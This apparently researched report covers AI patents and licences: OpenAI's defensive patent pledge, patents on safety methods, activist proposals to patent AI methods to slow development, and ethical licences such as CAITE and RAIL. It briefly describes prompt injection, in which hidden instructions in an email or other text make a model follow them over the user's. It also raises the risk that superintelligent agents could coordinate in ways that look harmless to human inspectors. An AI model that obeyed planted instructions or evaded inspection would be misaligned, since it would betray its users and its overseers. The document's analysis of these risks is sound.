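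The protection also ends for anyone who engages in "activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB argued in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that this could include competing with OpenAI or even criticising it fairly. If a rival's chatbot gave bad answers to customers who also used ChatGPT, OpenAI could say that the rival had harmed OpenAI's users. MBHB wondered whether a blog post criticising the pledge would also count as harm.

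A judge might refuse to read the exception that broadly, because a promise that excludes every competitor would be worth almost nothing. OpenAI may have been thinking of something narrower, such as a fake ChatGPT app that steals passwords. But the wording also leaves honest people at risk of being sued. If a researcher published a way to make ChatGPT give dangerous answers, OpenAI could argue that this harmed its users, and the researcher could argue that it protected them by getting the flaw fixed. The risk of bad publicity would give OpenAI a strong reason not to sue, but the pledge would not settle whether it could.

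The exception lets OpenAI withdraw protection from a developer whose product endangers people, so one could defend it as a safety measure. But it would influence developers' behaviour only if they knew in advance what was forbidden. The Broad Institute's gene-editing licences, by contrast, specify the uses they exclude.

Some lawyers thought OpenAI made the pledge because it was preparing for lawsuits from competitors and non-practising entities, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). Patents would deter only the competitors. In Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024), the patent lawyer Dina Blikshteyn called the pledge partly a public relations move by a company facing many copyright suits.

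OpenAI also gave up little by making the pledge. It had only 11 granted US patents at the time, while Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023 alone, according to MBHB. Crouch thought that OpenAI relied mainly on trade secrets to protect its most valuable technology. OpenAI kept those secrets, along with its rights under copyright and its contracts with users.

### Whether the pledge binds anyone

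MBHB argued that the pledge is an aspiration, not an obligation, because a statement on a website is not a contract in which each side gives something of value. On this view, OpenAI could withdraw the pledge at any time, and a company that OpenAI sued could not use it as a defence. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh, a law professor, said it was unclear whether the pledge had any legal backing, and that OpenAI would lose credibility if it broke its word.

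MBHB's view goes too far. American courts recognise a defence called equitable estoppel, which does not require a contract. A company can use it if the patent owner misled the company into reasonably believing it would not be sued, and if the company relied on that belief and would now suffer as a result. A start-up that read OpenAI's pledge, built its product around a patented method and kept a record of its reasons would have a serious argument.

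The exceptions would weaken that argument, though. OpenAI could reply that no reasonable company would feel protected by a promise that excludes anyone who harms OpenAI. The start-up would also have to pay for a lawsuit to find out who was right, so the promise would be of limited use in deciding what to build.

MBHB thought the pledge probably would not bind a buyer if OpenAI sold the patents. A buyer normally has to respect existing licences, but the pledge does not clearly grant one. In *High Point v. Sprint* (2016), however, the Federal Circuit applied estoppel against a later owner of telecommunications patents because earlier owners had let Sprint build its network without objecting. Estoppel might therefore protect companies that relied on the pledge before a sale, but probably not those that began relying on it afterwards.

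OpenAI could have removed most of this doubt by making a firmer pledge. In 2005 IBM irrevocably promised not to assert 500 named patents against open-source software, as Crouch noted. Google's pledge, which began in 2013 and covers certain patents, goes further. Google says the pledge is legally binding and undertakes to make any buyer of the patents honour it.

### What other developers have promised

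Google's commitments matter more than most because it has so many patents. It had overtaken IBM as the leader in generative AI patents, according to data from the research firm IFI Claims cited in Slashdot's *Google Dominates AI Patent Applications*. None of the large developers seems to have made a binding promise to let everyone use its patented safety methods. Their commitments cover particular software, customers or patents.

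| Developer | Commitment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Will use its patents only defensively | Vague exceptions; doubtful legal force |
| Google | Allows open-source software to use certain listed patents | Google can withdraw the protection from anyone who sues it over patents |
| Microsoft | Gives customers of its Azure cloud service access to some of its patents | Only for customers |
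| Meta | Licenses its rights in the Llama models to people who use them | Ends for anyone who sues over the claim that Llama infringes their rights |
| Anthropic | No public pledge on patents, apparently | |

The most useful commitments for AI safety may be in ordinary software licences, which people rarely discuss as patent pledges. In 2024 Google released the code for SynthID Text, its watermark for machine-written text, under the same Apache licence as TensorFlow. In 2025 OpenAI used that licence for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that judge whether text breaks a safety policy. The Apache licence gives users a free patent licence that the owner can't revoke at will, though it ends for a user who files a lawsuit claiming that the software infringes a patent.

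These licences cover the released software but not the method behind it. A developer that wrote its own watermarking program using the same method could not rely on Google's licence and would have to trust Google's general statement that it holds patents defensively. Few small developers would mind using Google's code, but a large company with its own systems might prefer not to.

### Patents on safety methods

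The clearest example of a patent on an AI safety method belongs to Preamble (2024), a start-up in Pittsburgh. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Preamble filed a preliminary application in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and announced in October 2024 that the patent office had granted the patent.

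Preamble announced that it now had the exclusive right to mitigate prompt injection in models that accept text, or to license its method of doing so. The patent cannot give the start-up control over every defence against prompt injection, one of the most serious security problems in AI, although the first part of the announcement implies this if read literally. The patent's summary describes a particular system, which labels trusted and untrusted instructions with incompatible sets of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and removes the untrusted ones. A developer could instead use a different and often good defence, such as making an AI agent ask for a person's approval before it sends money or deletes files.

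An OpenAI filing includes something much closer to the start-up's chatbot filter. It describes a transparent layer that sits over the programs on a user's computer and lets an AI agent click and type in them. Before the agent acts, a safety check examines the AI's description of its next action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. PatentVest lists this as a published application, so OpenAI could not yet enforce it. If the final claims require the transparent layer as well as the safety check, they would not cover a filter in an ordinary chatbot.

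In the OpenAI text-editing patent that IPKat examined, feedback training is one of the steps a company must perform to infringe. OpenAI could hardly have patented the basic method by then, because its researchers and DeepMind's had published it years earlier, which made it prior art. The published method is probably the most influential AI safety method that everyone is free to use.

It is fairer to say that OpenAI has patented safety features as parts of products than to conclude, as PatentVest does, that none of the company's patents covers a method for making models behave. PatentVest itself puts six of OpenAI's filings in a group labelled "training/scaling/safety" and describes the safety check in the overlay application in some detail. If OpenAI promised to share its safety patents, the promise might not cover those features, because the filings are mainly about something else.

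Anthropic has patented even less. PatentVest counts about 17 patent families, nearly all acquired, and some of the oldest came from IBM. Anthropic seems to have filed only one itself, on an AI agent that operates a computer. If that count is right, Anthropic has no published patent on Constitutional AI, its best-known safety method, which trains a model on an AI's judgements of whether answers follow a written set of principles. Anthropic published the method in 2022, so it is too late for anyone to patent the basic version.

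Developers have therefore left some of their most important safety methods unpatented. Training methods are easy to keep secret and patents on them are hard to enforce, which may explain this choice better than generosity does. The same reasoning suggests that a safety method is most likely to be patented when it is a visible part of a product, or when a small company like Preamble sells it.

### iQ Company's plans for safe superintelligence

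The most ambitious safety filings come from iQ Company, a small American firm whose founder, Craig Kaplan, has a background in cognitive science. Its *AI & AGI Patents Pending* lists ten applications with titles such as "Ethical and Safe Artificial General Intelligence" and "System and Methods for Safe Alignment of SuperIntelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses them.

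In November 2025 iQ listed all ten as pending. They are international applications, which never become patents by themselves. The applicant has to pursue them in each country separately, usually within 30 months of the earliest filing. The application numbers date from 2024, so the deadline for most or all of them has probably passed or will soon. iQ's list does not mention any applications in individual countries. Without such applications, iQ will have no enforceable rights.

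iQ's summaries describe goals rather than methods. According to one, designers must make superintelligence "align, and stay aligned, with human values". Goals can't be patented, and a claim to keeping superintelligence aligned, without a particular way to do it, would fail for several reasons, including that nobody could learn from it how to do so. Any patents granted from these applications will have to be much narrower than the titles suggest. Kaplan does know how to get patents granted, since iQ lists more than a dozen on older inventions, including forecasting systems and online advertising.

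Kaplan outlines his design in a white paper, *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (2024). The design would connect many AI agents and millions of people through a network that works by explicit rules. The agents could be as opaque as today's models, but people could inspect what passes between them. Kaplan compares this to a society that regulates what people do without needing to know how their brains work. Participants would vote on the values that the system follows.

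The comparison is useful but also shows a weakness. Laws work partly because no citizen is vastly cleverer than the police. If the agents were much cleverer than the people inspecting the network, they might coordinate in ways that looked harmless. Kaplan concedes that his designs do not guarantee the system's values will stay the same, but claims that the system would remain safe even when people could no longer keep up with it. The white paper reports no experiment that tests either point.

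Kaplan argues that his design would be both the fastest and the safest route to superintelligence, and that a company or country that got there two or three years early might come to dominate the market. This may be a good way to sell the design, since a company will adopt a safe design more readily if it also makes money. But the profit he describes depends on having the technology before others do, while the safety benefit would be greatest if every developer used it. A patent owner would therefore have to choose between selling one company a head start and licensing the design to everyone.

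iQ has not published licence terms that would show which it prefers. iQ Company's *Consulting* states that "Basic designs are free" and that organisations and researchers working on AI safety can use Kaplan's research without charge, while a select group of clients can pay for advice. That appears to refer to ten white papers. It does not clearly give anyone permission to build a patented system, and it leaves open what a commercial developer would pay.

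iQ's patent applications show what someone hopes to control, but for now they are weaker evidence that anyone actually controls it. The largest developers could probably ignore them.

### No known lawsuits so far

No one appears to have sued an AI developer for infringing a patent on a safety method for modern AI models. The closest case is Columbia's lawsuit over antivirus software. When Preamble announced its patent, it mentioned its right to license the method but did not mention lawsuits.

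In 2023 Junade Ali and Frances Liu announced a defence against prompt injection, for which they had a provisional US patent application, and said they would not enforce their rights to it, according to *Prompt injection*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The promise had little legal effect in itself, because a provisional application cannot be enforced and lapses after a year unless the inventor files a full one.

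The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that safety patents do no harm. Preamble's patent is only two years old, and Columbia sued years after it first discussed a licence with the maker of Norton. Owners may also have demanded royalties in private.

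## Proposals to use patents to slow AI or set conditions on it

AI developers mostly describe their patents as protection against other people's lawsuits. Some people who worry about AI have proposed using patents more aggressively, by patenting important methods and refusing to license them so that the technology develops more slowly. Others would let anyone use an AI model if they accept certain ethical conditions, which an independent body would enforce.

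### Patenting methods in order to withhold them

In August 2012, a $15 million investment in the AI start-up Vicarious prompted an early version of the idea of using patents to slow AI. In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, posted on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, the user lincolnquirk (2012) imagined that the investment would set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. In this scenario, about a third of the money would pay for 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research, and nobody would have a strong incentive to make AGI safe. lincolnquirk asked readers for ways to prevent this.

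One commenter replied with a plan to patent every conceivable way of building AGI, in every country that grants patents, and to refuse permission to build anything similar until its safety was assured. The commenter thought other ideas were better, and listed this one's flaws so that anyone who had the same idea later would find them.

Two of the listed flaws are based on legal mistakes. The comment says US patents last 14 years, which was then the term for ornamental designs, but a patent on a method lasts 20 years from filing. The commenter had also heard that only the best available design can be patented, so refusing to license it would leave every inferior design free to use. In fact, an invention has to be new and not obvious, but it doesn't have to be the best. The concern is still valid, because developers who can't get a licence for a safe design may well build a less safe one.

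The plan's scope is a bigger problem. A patent must describe its invention well enough for skilled people to make it, and nobody in 2012 could describe how to build AGI. The Supreme Court enforced this requirement strictly in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), a case about cholesterol drugs. Amgen had described 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that worked in the same way, potentially millions, and the Court unanimously held the claims invalid. Someone who tried to patent all routes to AGI could validly claim only the routes they could describe in detail.

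A LessWrong user later asked a more modest question in *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*. The user doubted that aggressively enforcing software patents would be sufficient or even desirable, but thought it might be one deterrent among several, and asked whether MIRI could attempt it. The main answer came from someone who worked on AI and held a few software patents. This person replied that a useful patent has to be hard to work around and has to cover something whose use outsiders can detect. Outsiders can't detect the use of most methods that matter for safety.

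*Patent Trolling to Save the World* calls for "activist patent trolls" to invent harmful but profitable technologies before anyone else does, patent them, and sue anyone who uses them. Its author, who admits to knowing next to nothing about patent law, argues that billions of animals would have been better off if an animal lover had patented the battery cage and kept it from farms for twenty years. Inventors could also sell such patents at a discount to a nonprofit, which would file the lawsuits.

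A reader worried that this resembled gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn how to stop it. The reply was that such research would stop without grants, whereas somebody will probably invent a profitable technology anyway. That answer works only if the activist is slightly ahead of everyone else, because an activist who is far ahead introduces a harmful idea decades before anyone else would have.

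### The flash attention example

The post's main AI example is flash attention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a step called attention compares every piece of a text with other pieces. Flash attention gets the same result, apart from rounding, but faster, because it works in small blocks that fit into the fastest part of a chip's memory, so the chip spends less time moving data. According to the post, if an activist had patented the method and refused to license it, transformers would have been slower and less profitable, and fewer researchers would have worked on dangerous capabilities.

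Dao and colleagues reported training one language model three times as fast as a widely used implementation, and a second 15 per cent faster than the existing speed record. If developers quadruple their computing power every year, losing a threefold speed-up would set them back by about nine and a half months, and losing a 15 per cent speed-up by about five weeks. The setback might be larger for models that process long documents, where attention accounts for more of the computation. But the setback would happen only once, and progress would then continue from a slightly lower level.

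An activist would probably not have achieved even that. Google researchers had published a related way to save memory in December 2021, and Nvidia researchers had published one of the underlying calculations in 2018. A valid patent could not have claimed either, which would have left room to design around it. Eligibility might have been less of an obstacle, since the method improves how a computer works. But a patent filed in early 2022 could easily have taken until 2024 or later to issue, and by then programmers had built flash attention into widely used software.

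### Detecting infringement and stopping it

Flash attention doesn't change a model's answers, so a customer of a closed AI company would see only that the answers arrived quickly, which could have many causes. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* concedes that secretive laboratories could probably get away with using patented methods.

In the United States, a patent owner can demand internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, but it first needs enough facts to make its accusation plausible. Those facts might come from a disgruntled employee or from a research paper the company published. Freilich (2023) argues that AI tools and other developments are making patents much easier to find and enforce, after a long period in which companies could safely ignore most of them. Such tools should help an activist spot infringement that leaves public traces, but they can't show what happens on a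 laboratory's own servers.

Developers who publish their code would therefore be the easiest for an activist to sue, and their models are also the easiest for outsiders to inspect. The 2012 commenter similarly warned that patents would restrain people who obey the law and leave AGI to people who don't.

A commenter under *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines* suggested patenting visible applications instead, such as text translation services or self-driving cars, but acknowledged that both were far too old to patent. An activist would have to predict the next such application before anyone else, and the AI worker who gave the main answer saw no reason to think MIRI would be good at that. A claim broad enough to cover a whole application would also risk rejection as an abstract idea.

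Even an activist who proves infringement may be unable to stop it. In *Are We About to Experience AI-Created Bionic Patent Trolls?*, the patent attorney Plotkin (2024) notes that injunctions have been harder to get since *eBay*. An activist here would have no lost sales to point to, like the activists who tried to patent part-human animals, and would have to persuade a judge that a method for running chatbots faster is itself dangerous. Otherwise the court would probably set a royalty. It would base the amount on what a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed to, so an owner who wanted to forbid the method could not make the royalty prohibitive.

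The lawsuit would also take years. The AI worker pointed out that in a fast takeoff (a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it), "by the time litigation is over, so is the game." Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, makes a similar complaint about courts and AI in general, but acknowledges that courts sometimes move quickly, as when a federal judge blocked the US Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A patent owner can also ask for a quick order, but must show that it will probably win, which is difficult with an untested software patent.

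### Whether activist patents would spread secrets

Patenting an invention makes it public, which is a problem if the invention is dangerous. Applicants who file only in the United States can ask the patent office to keep the application secret until the patent is granted, but they must then forgo patents in most other countries. Those who want wider coverage must accept publication after about 18 months. Either way, people in countries without the patent can read it and use the invention.

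A reader of *Patent Trolling to Save the World* argued that if activists started suing AI laboratories, the laboratories might build defensive portfolios by patenting methods they currently keep secret, which would make those methods public. A participant who appears to be the post's author replied that this argument had changed their mind about using the strategy against AI risk. They remained curious about using it in other fields, such as animal welfare and public health.

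The argument is weaker than that reaction suggests, because a laboratory cannot use a defensive patent portfolio to countersue an activist who has no products. A laboratory may also have a defence that requires no patent, because since 2011 US law has protected companies that were using a method commercially, even in secret, at least a year before someone else applied to patent it.

The laboratories would still have some reason to reveal their methods, because the defence for earlier users requires strong evidence and doesn't cover methods that a company adopted only a few months before the activist filed. A laboratory might publish those methods as prior art so that an activist couldn't patent them. But it would gain little from rushing to build a patent portfolio, since the activist would have nothing to lose in a countersuit.

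Another reader, who wanted to avoid doing dangerous research, proposed patenting many untested ideas and suing whoever got one to work. American law doesn't require an inventor to build a working version, and language models would make the applications cheap to write. But an application that doesn't explain how to make the idea work is likely to fail for the same reason Amgen's did. If it does explain, the activist has done some of the research the plan was supposed to avoid.

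### Money, rival patents and borders

The reader who raised the disclosure problem thought an activist would need hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the AI laboratories, although it might start with less and win the rest in court. *Summary of Testimony* (2013), which an academic prepared for a hearing in the US House of Representatives, estimated that finding out in litigation what a patent covers costs $1 million to $6 million. At that rate, $100 million would pay for 16 to 100 lawsuits. That might not be enough, because an activist might have to sue every large developer separately over each patent and also defend each patent at the patent office.

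An ordinary patent troll keeps its costs down by settling for less than a lawsuit would cost the other side. An activist who wants an AI developer to stop can't settle that way. The activist would get money only by winning, and the developer would have a strong reason to spend heavily on invalidating the patent. A participant in the forum discussion *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly* thought that bad patents do harm when the opponents are unequal, and that courts strike them down when two corporations fight over them.

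Large companies could also respond by filing more patents. Graham argues in *Are Software Patents Evil?* that such patents serve mainly to threaten countersuits, but each new filing also adds to the prior art and leaves less for an activist to claim. EFF staff told Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation, that Microsoft obtained 5 patents in its first ten years and was then getting 4,000 to 5,000 a year.

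The numbers in AI are even larger. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026) reports that the US patent office granted more than 32,000 patents in 2025 in the class that includes neural networks and machine learning, compared with 426 in 2008. An activist with 100 of them would have owned about 0.3 per cent of that year's total. The article counts only 53 lawsuits filed in 2025 over patents in this class, but predicts many more, because patent suits tend to lag behind products.

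An activist would threaten small companies most, as other trolls do. McGovern, in *Keep Patent Trolls in Check*, warns that proposals from the patent office and Congress would strengthen trolls and hurt start-ups. The same changes would make an activist's patents harder to challenge. Large laboratories could still afford to fight, so the activist would probably slow down those laboratories' smaller competitors.

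The twenty-year limit on patents is a less serious objection than it first appears. If an activist patents something ten years before anyone else would have thought of it, the patent can delay its use by up to ten years. If the activist is 25 years early, the patent expires five years before the technology would otherwise have existed, and the plan backfires. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* mentions this risk but suggests that people probably invent most profitable things within twenty years of their becoming possible. AI methods go out of date much faster than that, so the two or three years before a patent issues probably matter more than its expiry date.

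The post also accepts that patents apply only within national borders, but argues that American patents could still influence AI worldwide because the United States leads in research and industry. A company could avoid an American patent on a training method by training its model abroad, because US courts treat a method as used in the country only if every step happens there. It could then send the finished model to the United States over the internet. The Federal Circuit has read the law against importing the products of a patented process as covering only physical goods. It has also ruled that the ITC, which banned imports of Bosch's table saw, cannot block digital files. Patents on running a model would be harder to avoid, since a company may want its servers close to its customers.

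Many countries outside the United States can grant compulsory licences when a patent goes unused, and an activist would have trouble finding a legitimate excuse for not using one. One participant compared activist patents to the economist Alex Tabarrok's idea of buying coal mines to leave the coal in the ground, and was fairly sure that patents had no "use it or lose it" rule. That is true in the United States because of the *Paper Bag* case.

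### Ethical terms that follow a model

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner, who research law and health data, proposed Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE) in *Science* in 2023. They wanted to influence how people use AI without holding back its development. Schmit and Wagner explain the proposal more fully for general readers in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*.

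The scheme extends copyleft, in which a creator lets people reuse a work on condition that anything they make from it carries the same terms. Suppose a laboratory releases a model that generates video, and its licence requires users to label deepfakes. The scheme might then work like this:

1. The laboratory makes the model available for free under the licence, and gives a separate enforcement body the power to act against violations.
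2. A company builds an app on the model. It may do so only if it accepts the terms and passes them on to its own customers.
3. An advertising agency accepts the terms when it starts using the app, then publishes a fake video of an actor without a label.
4. One of the agency's employees reports the video to the enforcement body, which encourages whistleblowing.
5. The enforcement body fines the agency, although the laboratory has never dealt with the agency and may not know it exists.

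Schmit and Wagner call the enforcement body a "troll for good" because, like a patent troll, it would collect legal rights from many owners and use them against offenders without making any products. It would also publish guidance, warn about harmful models and recall them. Schmit and Wagner hope that as more developers joined, companies outside the scheme would struggle to survive without the shared models and data.

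### What the terms would rest on

CAITE doesn't need patents, despite its comparison with patent trolls. Schmit and Wagner's main precedent is Creative Commons, a set of copyright licences for photographs, songs and other works. Whom a licence term can bind depends a great deal on the legal right that supports it.

| Right | Whom it can bind | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Anyone who uses the claimed invention, even if they developed it independently | The developer may have no patent, and a court may only order payment |
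| Copyright | Anyone who copies or adapts a protected work | A trained model may not be a protected work |
| Contract | Only people who agreed to the terms | Someone who finds a leaked copy has agreed to nothing |

American courts will enforce open-source conditions through copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that a company that ignored such conditions could be liable for infringement. But copyright protects human expression, and an AI model consists mostly of numbers that a computer calculated during training. If copyright does not cover those numbers, the model's license terms bind only people who agreed to them.

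A patent would give the terms wider reach, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a dispute over refilled printer cartridges, that a patent owner who sells a product can't use the patent to control what happens to it afterwards. A developer that wants its terms to reach later users would have to license the technology instead of selling copies outright.

The enforcement body would also have difficulty suing in American courts. The company Righthaven tried something similar with copyright, acquiring rights in newspaper articles and suing bloggers who had copied them. An appeals court held in 2013 that Righthaven couldn't sue, because the newspaper had kept control of the articles and handed over little more than the right to bring lawsuits. Patent law has a comparable rule, so developers would have to give the enforcement body real control over their models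 or join its lawsuits, and many would be reluctant to do either.

A private organisation also can't fine people as a government can. It could write fixed payments into the licence, but American courts generally won't enforce a contract term meant to punish. Schmit and Wagner describe the enforcement body as "quasi-governmental", which suggests they want it to have some public authority. Giving it that authority would probably take legislation, and they proposed the scheme because legislation is too slow.

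### Who would write the terms

Schmit and Wagner do not specify who would run the enforcement body or where it would be housed. They want a community that includes people affected by AI to choose and revise the ethical standards. They also say the enforcement body would be accountable to AI developers, which would give the companies it polices a good deal of power over it. Critics of the Broad Institute's gene-editing licences objected that outsiders had no say in the terms. CAITE would give some outsiders a say, but someone would still have to choose them.

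The scheme would struggle to respond quickly to new dangers while also giving users lasting permission. If the enforcement body could revise the terms for people already using a model, a company would take a serious risk by building a product on it. If new terms applied only to new releases, people could continue to use old models under the old terms.

Nobody seems to have set up the enforcement body or released a model under a CAITE licence. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are simpler and far more widely used. They let people use and adapt a model but forbid a list of harmful uses and require users to pass on the same restrictions. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids, among other things, exploiting children, giving medical advice and spreading false information to harm others. It grants permission under both the contributors' copyrights and their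 patents. Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that some 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences with such restrictions by the end of 2023.

The adoption of RAIL licences shows that developers are willing to attach ethical terms to a model, but not that users obey them. RAIL has no common enforcement body, so each developer has to find violations and sue over them itself, and no one appears to have done so. CAITE was designed to provide a common enforcer. Many open-source programmers reject licences with ethical terms because the usual definition of open source rules out restrictions on what people may use software for.

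*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a licence meant to keep AI open. Programmers would attach it to their code, and anyone who trained a generative model on that code would have to apply copyleft terms to the model. The proposal relies on copyright, so it works best if developers need permission to train on other people's code. In 2025 American judges reached different conclusions on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, which requires no permission. If training is fair use, a developer that had not agreed to the licence could ignore it.

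The contextual licence would also do less to prevent misuse than CAITE or RAIL. Making a model open gives the public more control over it but also gives criminals access. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that additional regulation must accompany their licence.

A developer who dislikes the terms of any of these licences can avoid them by starting from a different model. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no restrictions. A patent on something that every model needed could prevent this, much as the Broad Institute's patents let it set rules for a large part of the gene-editing industry. Google's patents on the transformer may come closest, but Google does not appear to have used them to impose safety terms.

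## The arguments over patenting AI safety methods

People who invent a way of making AI models safer usually want every developer to use it, unlike activists who patent a way of making models faster so that nobody will use it. Patenting a safety method makes sense for these inventors only if the patent helps the method spread, pays for more research, or stops someone else from restricting it. Few people have written about patents on AI safety methods. Most of the arguments come from debates about patents on AI in general, gene editing and food, and applying them to safety methods takes some inference.

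### How a patent could hold a safety method back

Calvin and Leung argue that more AI patents would make lawsuits more likely, which could discourage innovation and slow the industry's growth. The argument seems stronger for safety methods than for AI in general. A developer will often risk a lawsuit to offer a feature its customers demand, but it can leave out an optional safety filter and lose few customers.

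A patent owner can avoid deterring developers by licensing the patent to everyone for free, as long as developers trust the terms to last. In 1994 National Semiconductor promised to license its patents on a way for Ethernet devices to agree on a connection speed, for a one-time fee of $1,000 per company. A standards body then adopted the method. A later owner of the patents, Negotiated Data Solutions, demanded far more from companies that could no longer avoid the technology. The FTC made it honour the original offer, but only in 2008. Feeney and colleagues had the same worry about gene-editing patents.

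As with other patents, small developers have the most to fear from a lawsuit over a safety patent. The patent's owner could exempt them. Meta's licence for its Llama models similarly lets most companies use the models for free but requires those with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

Academics who test safety methods can also be sued for infringement. Calvin and Leung point out that the United States, unlike the EU, has no exemption for university research. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that a university's non-profit status did not excuse its use of a former professor's patented laser equipment. Patent owners seldom sue academics, and Sampat and Williams found that gene patents had little effect on research. But a safety researcher may rebuild a patented filter to show that it fails, which gives the owner a motive to sue that gene patent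 owners rarely have.

Merges and Nelson object that broad early patents slow later improvements. Their objection applies here too, but American courts would probably reject a claim to all screening of chatbot answers. A narrower patent leaves room for better variants, and anyone who patents an improvement has something to trade for permission to use the original.

A patent can also make a product look safer than it is. Nobody seems to have made this argument about AI safety, but Calvin and Leung show that a patent can be a poor sign of real invention. The Chinese government rewards researchers for filing patents, and owners there abandon 61 per cent of "utility model" patents, which get a lighter examination, and 37 per cent of invention patents before they expire, compared with 15 per cent in the United States. An examiner checks whether a filter is new, not whether it stops attacks, so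 a customer learns very little from the words "patented safety technology" in a brochure. Companies can make similar boasts in a blog post, though, and a patent at least has to describe the method.

### What a patent could do for safety

An independent safety company may need patents more than a large AI developer does, because large developers also profit from their data, computing power and customers. A start-up that sells only a safety filter has none of these. Calvin and Leung observe that AI investment grew enormously while the law on AI patents was unsettled, which suggests that innovation does not depend on patents, but this may not hold for such a start-up.

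Even so, the method may be only a small part of what the start-up sells. Attackers keep finding new ways to trick a filter, so customers will pay for regular updates. The start-up could publish its method and keep its latest collection of attacks secret. A patent would matter more for a safety method that needs no updates, such as a tamper-resistant part of a chip.

Patents can also encourage secrecy, although they are supposed to reward inventors for publishing what they would otherwise hide. Calvin and Leung, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describe how AI companies competing for patents may each hide unfinished research so that nobody else can use it to file first. A company that releases a model made with someone else's patented method also gives the patent's owner evidence for a lawsuit. Many American companies tell their engineers not to read patents, because a court can triple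 the damages against a company that infringed knowingly. Training methods are especially likely to stay secret, because patents on them are hard to enforce.

An inventor may also want a patent to decide who can use a method. Calvin and Leung suggest that a company could refuse on moral grounds to license its patents to makers of autonomous weapons. Refusing would achieve little in the United States, where military contractors do not need the owner's permission. Calvin and Leung acknowledge the same about surveillance. A refusal would be more effective against companies that sell to private customers.

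A reckless developer that can't license a safety method, such as a filter for its chatbot, may release the chatbot with no filter at all. Refusing the licence helps only if the developer wants the filter enough to change its behaviour.

### An inventor who wanted wide use

Michelle Hauser, whose question appears in EA Forum's *Intellectual property*, faced this choice in another field. As a doctoral student, she had found a new way to produce cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and thought it might become as cheap as ordinary meat. Her supervisor let her decide whether to patent the method. She wanted to help the whole field and planned to publish it either way. But her university's technology transfer office, which patents and licenses research, would own most of any patent and probably build a start-up around it.

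Most of the people who answered her favoured a patent. Producing meat on a large scale takes factories, and investors want something competitors can't copy. One person relayed a Stanford law professor's view that a large company might avoid a method that was free for anyone to use, for fear that a competitor would use it too and undercut its price. Another pointed to vaccines that nobody manufactures because they aren't profitable enough. A third suggested looking for charitable funding first and patenting only if that failed.

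Some also warned that someone else could patent the method if Hauser didn't, but this was mostly a mistake, since publishing the method would prevent it. Hauser feared that a company would make a small change and patent the result. One person asked why a patent would help, since a company could also patent a small change to a patented method. A patent would help her side bargain. A company can freely use a method that is published but not patented and keep its improvement to itself, but it needs permission to use a patented method, and the owner can ask for access to the improvement in return.

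The harder problem was that the university would control the patent and decide whether to offer free licences, as Hauser would have liked. One suggestion was to tell the university before filing that she would publish immediately unless it agreed to license the method widely. That threat has some force, because publication would end the chance of a patent in many countries, though not immediately in the United States. Engineers at AI companies usually have even less say, because their contracts give their employer any invention they make at work.

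The case for patenting cultivated meat applies only partly to AI. Copying a published filter takes some engineering time but doesn't require a factory. A developer also installs a filter mainly to protect its own chatbot, so it has little reason to care whether competitors get the same filter for free. The case applies better to safety hardware, because a chipmaker might not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip that records how developers train their models if any competitor could copy the design.

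### When the law requires a method

A patent on a safety method becomes more valuable when the law requires developers to use that method. Laws in Europe and the United States now require AI developers to mark their systems' output.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Systems put on the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from the start, and older systems have until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

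Neither law names a patented technique. The European Commission says that marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account what they cost. A provider could argue that a very high royalty is a cost that justifies choosing another technique, but hardly that it excuses the provider from marking anything. As long as several techniques satisfy the law, no single patent owner can charge for access to the whole European market.

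In practice the choice may be narrower. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply, which companies can rely on if they sign it. Others must show national authorities that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft (European Commission, 2026). A patent on something the code expects could therefore affect nearly all the large Western developers.

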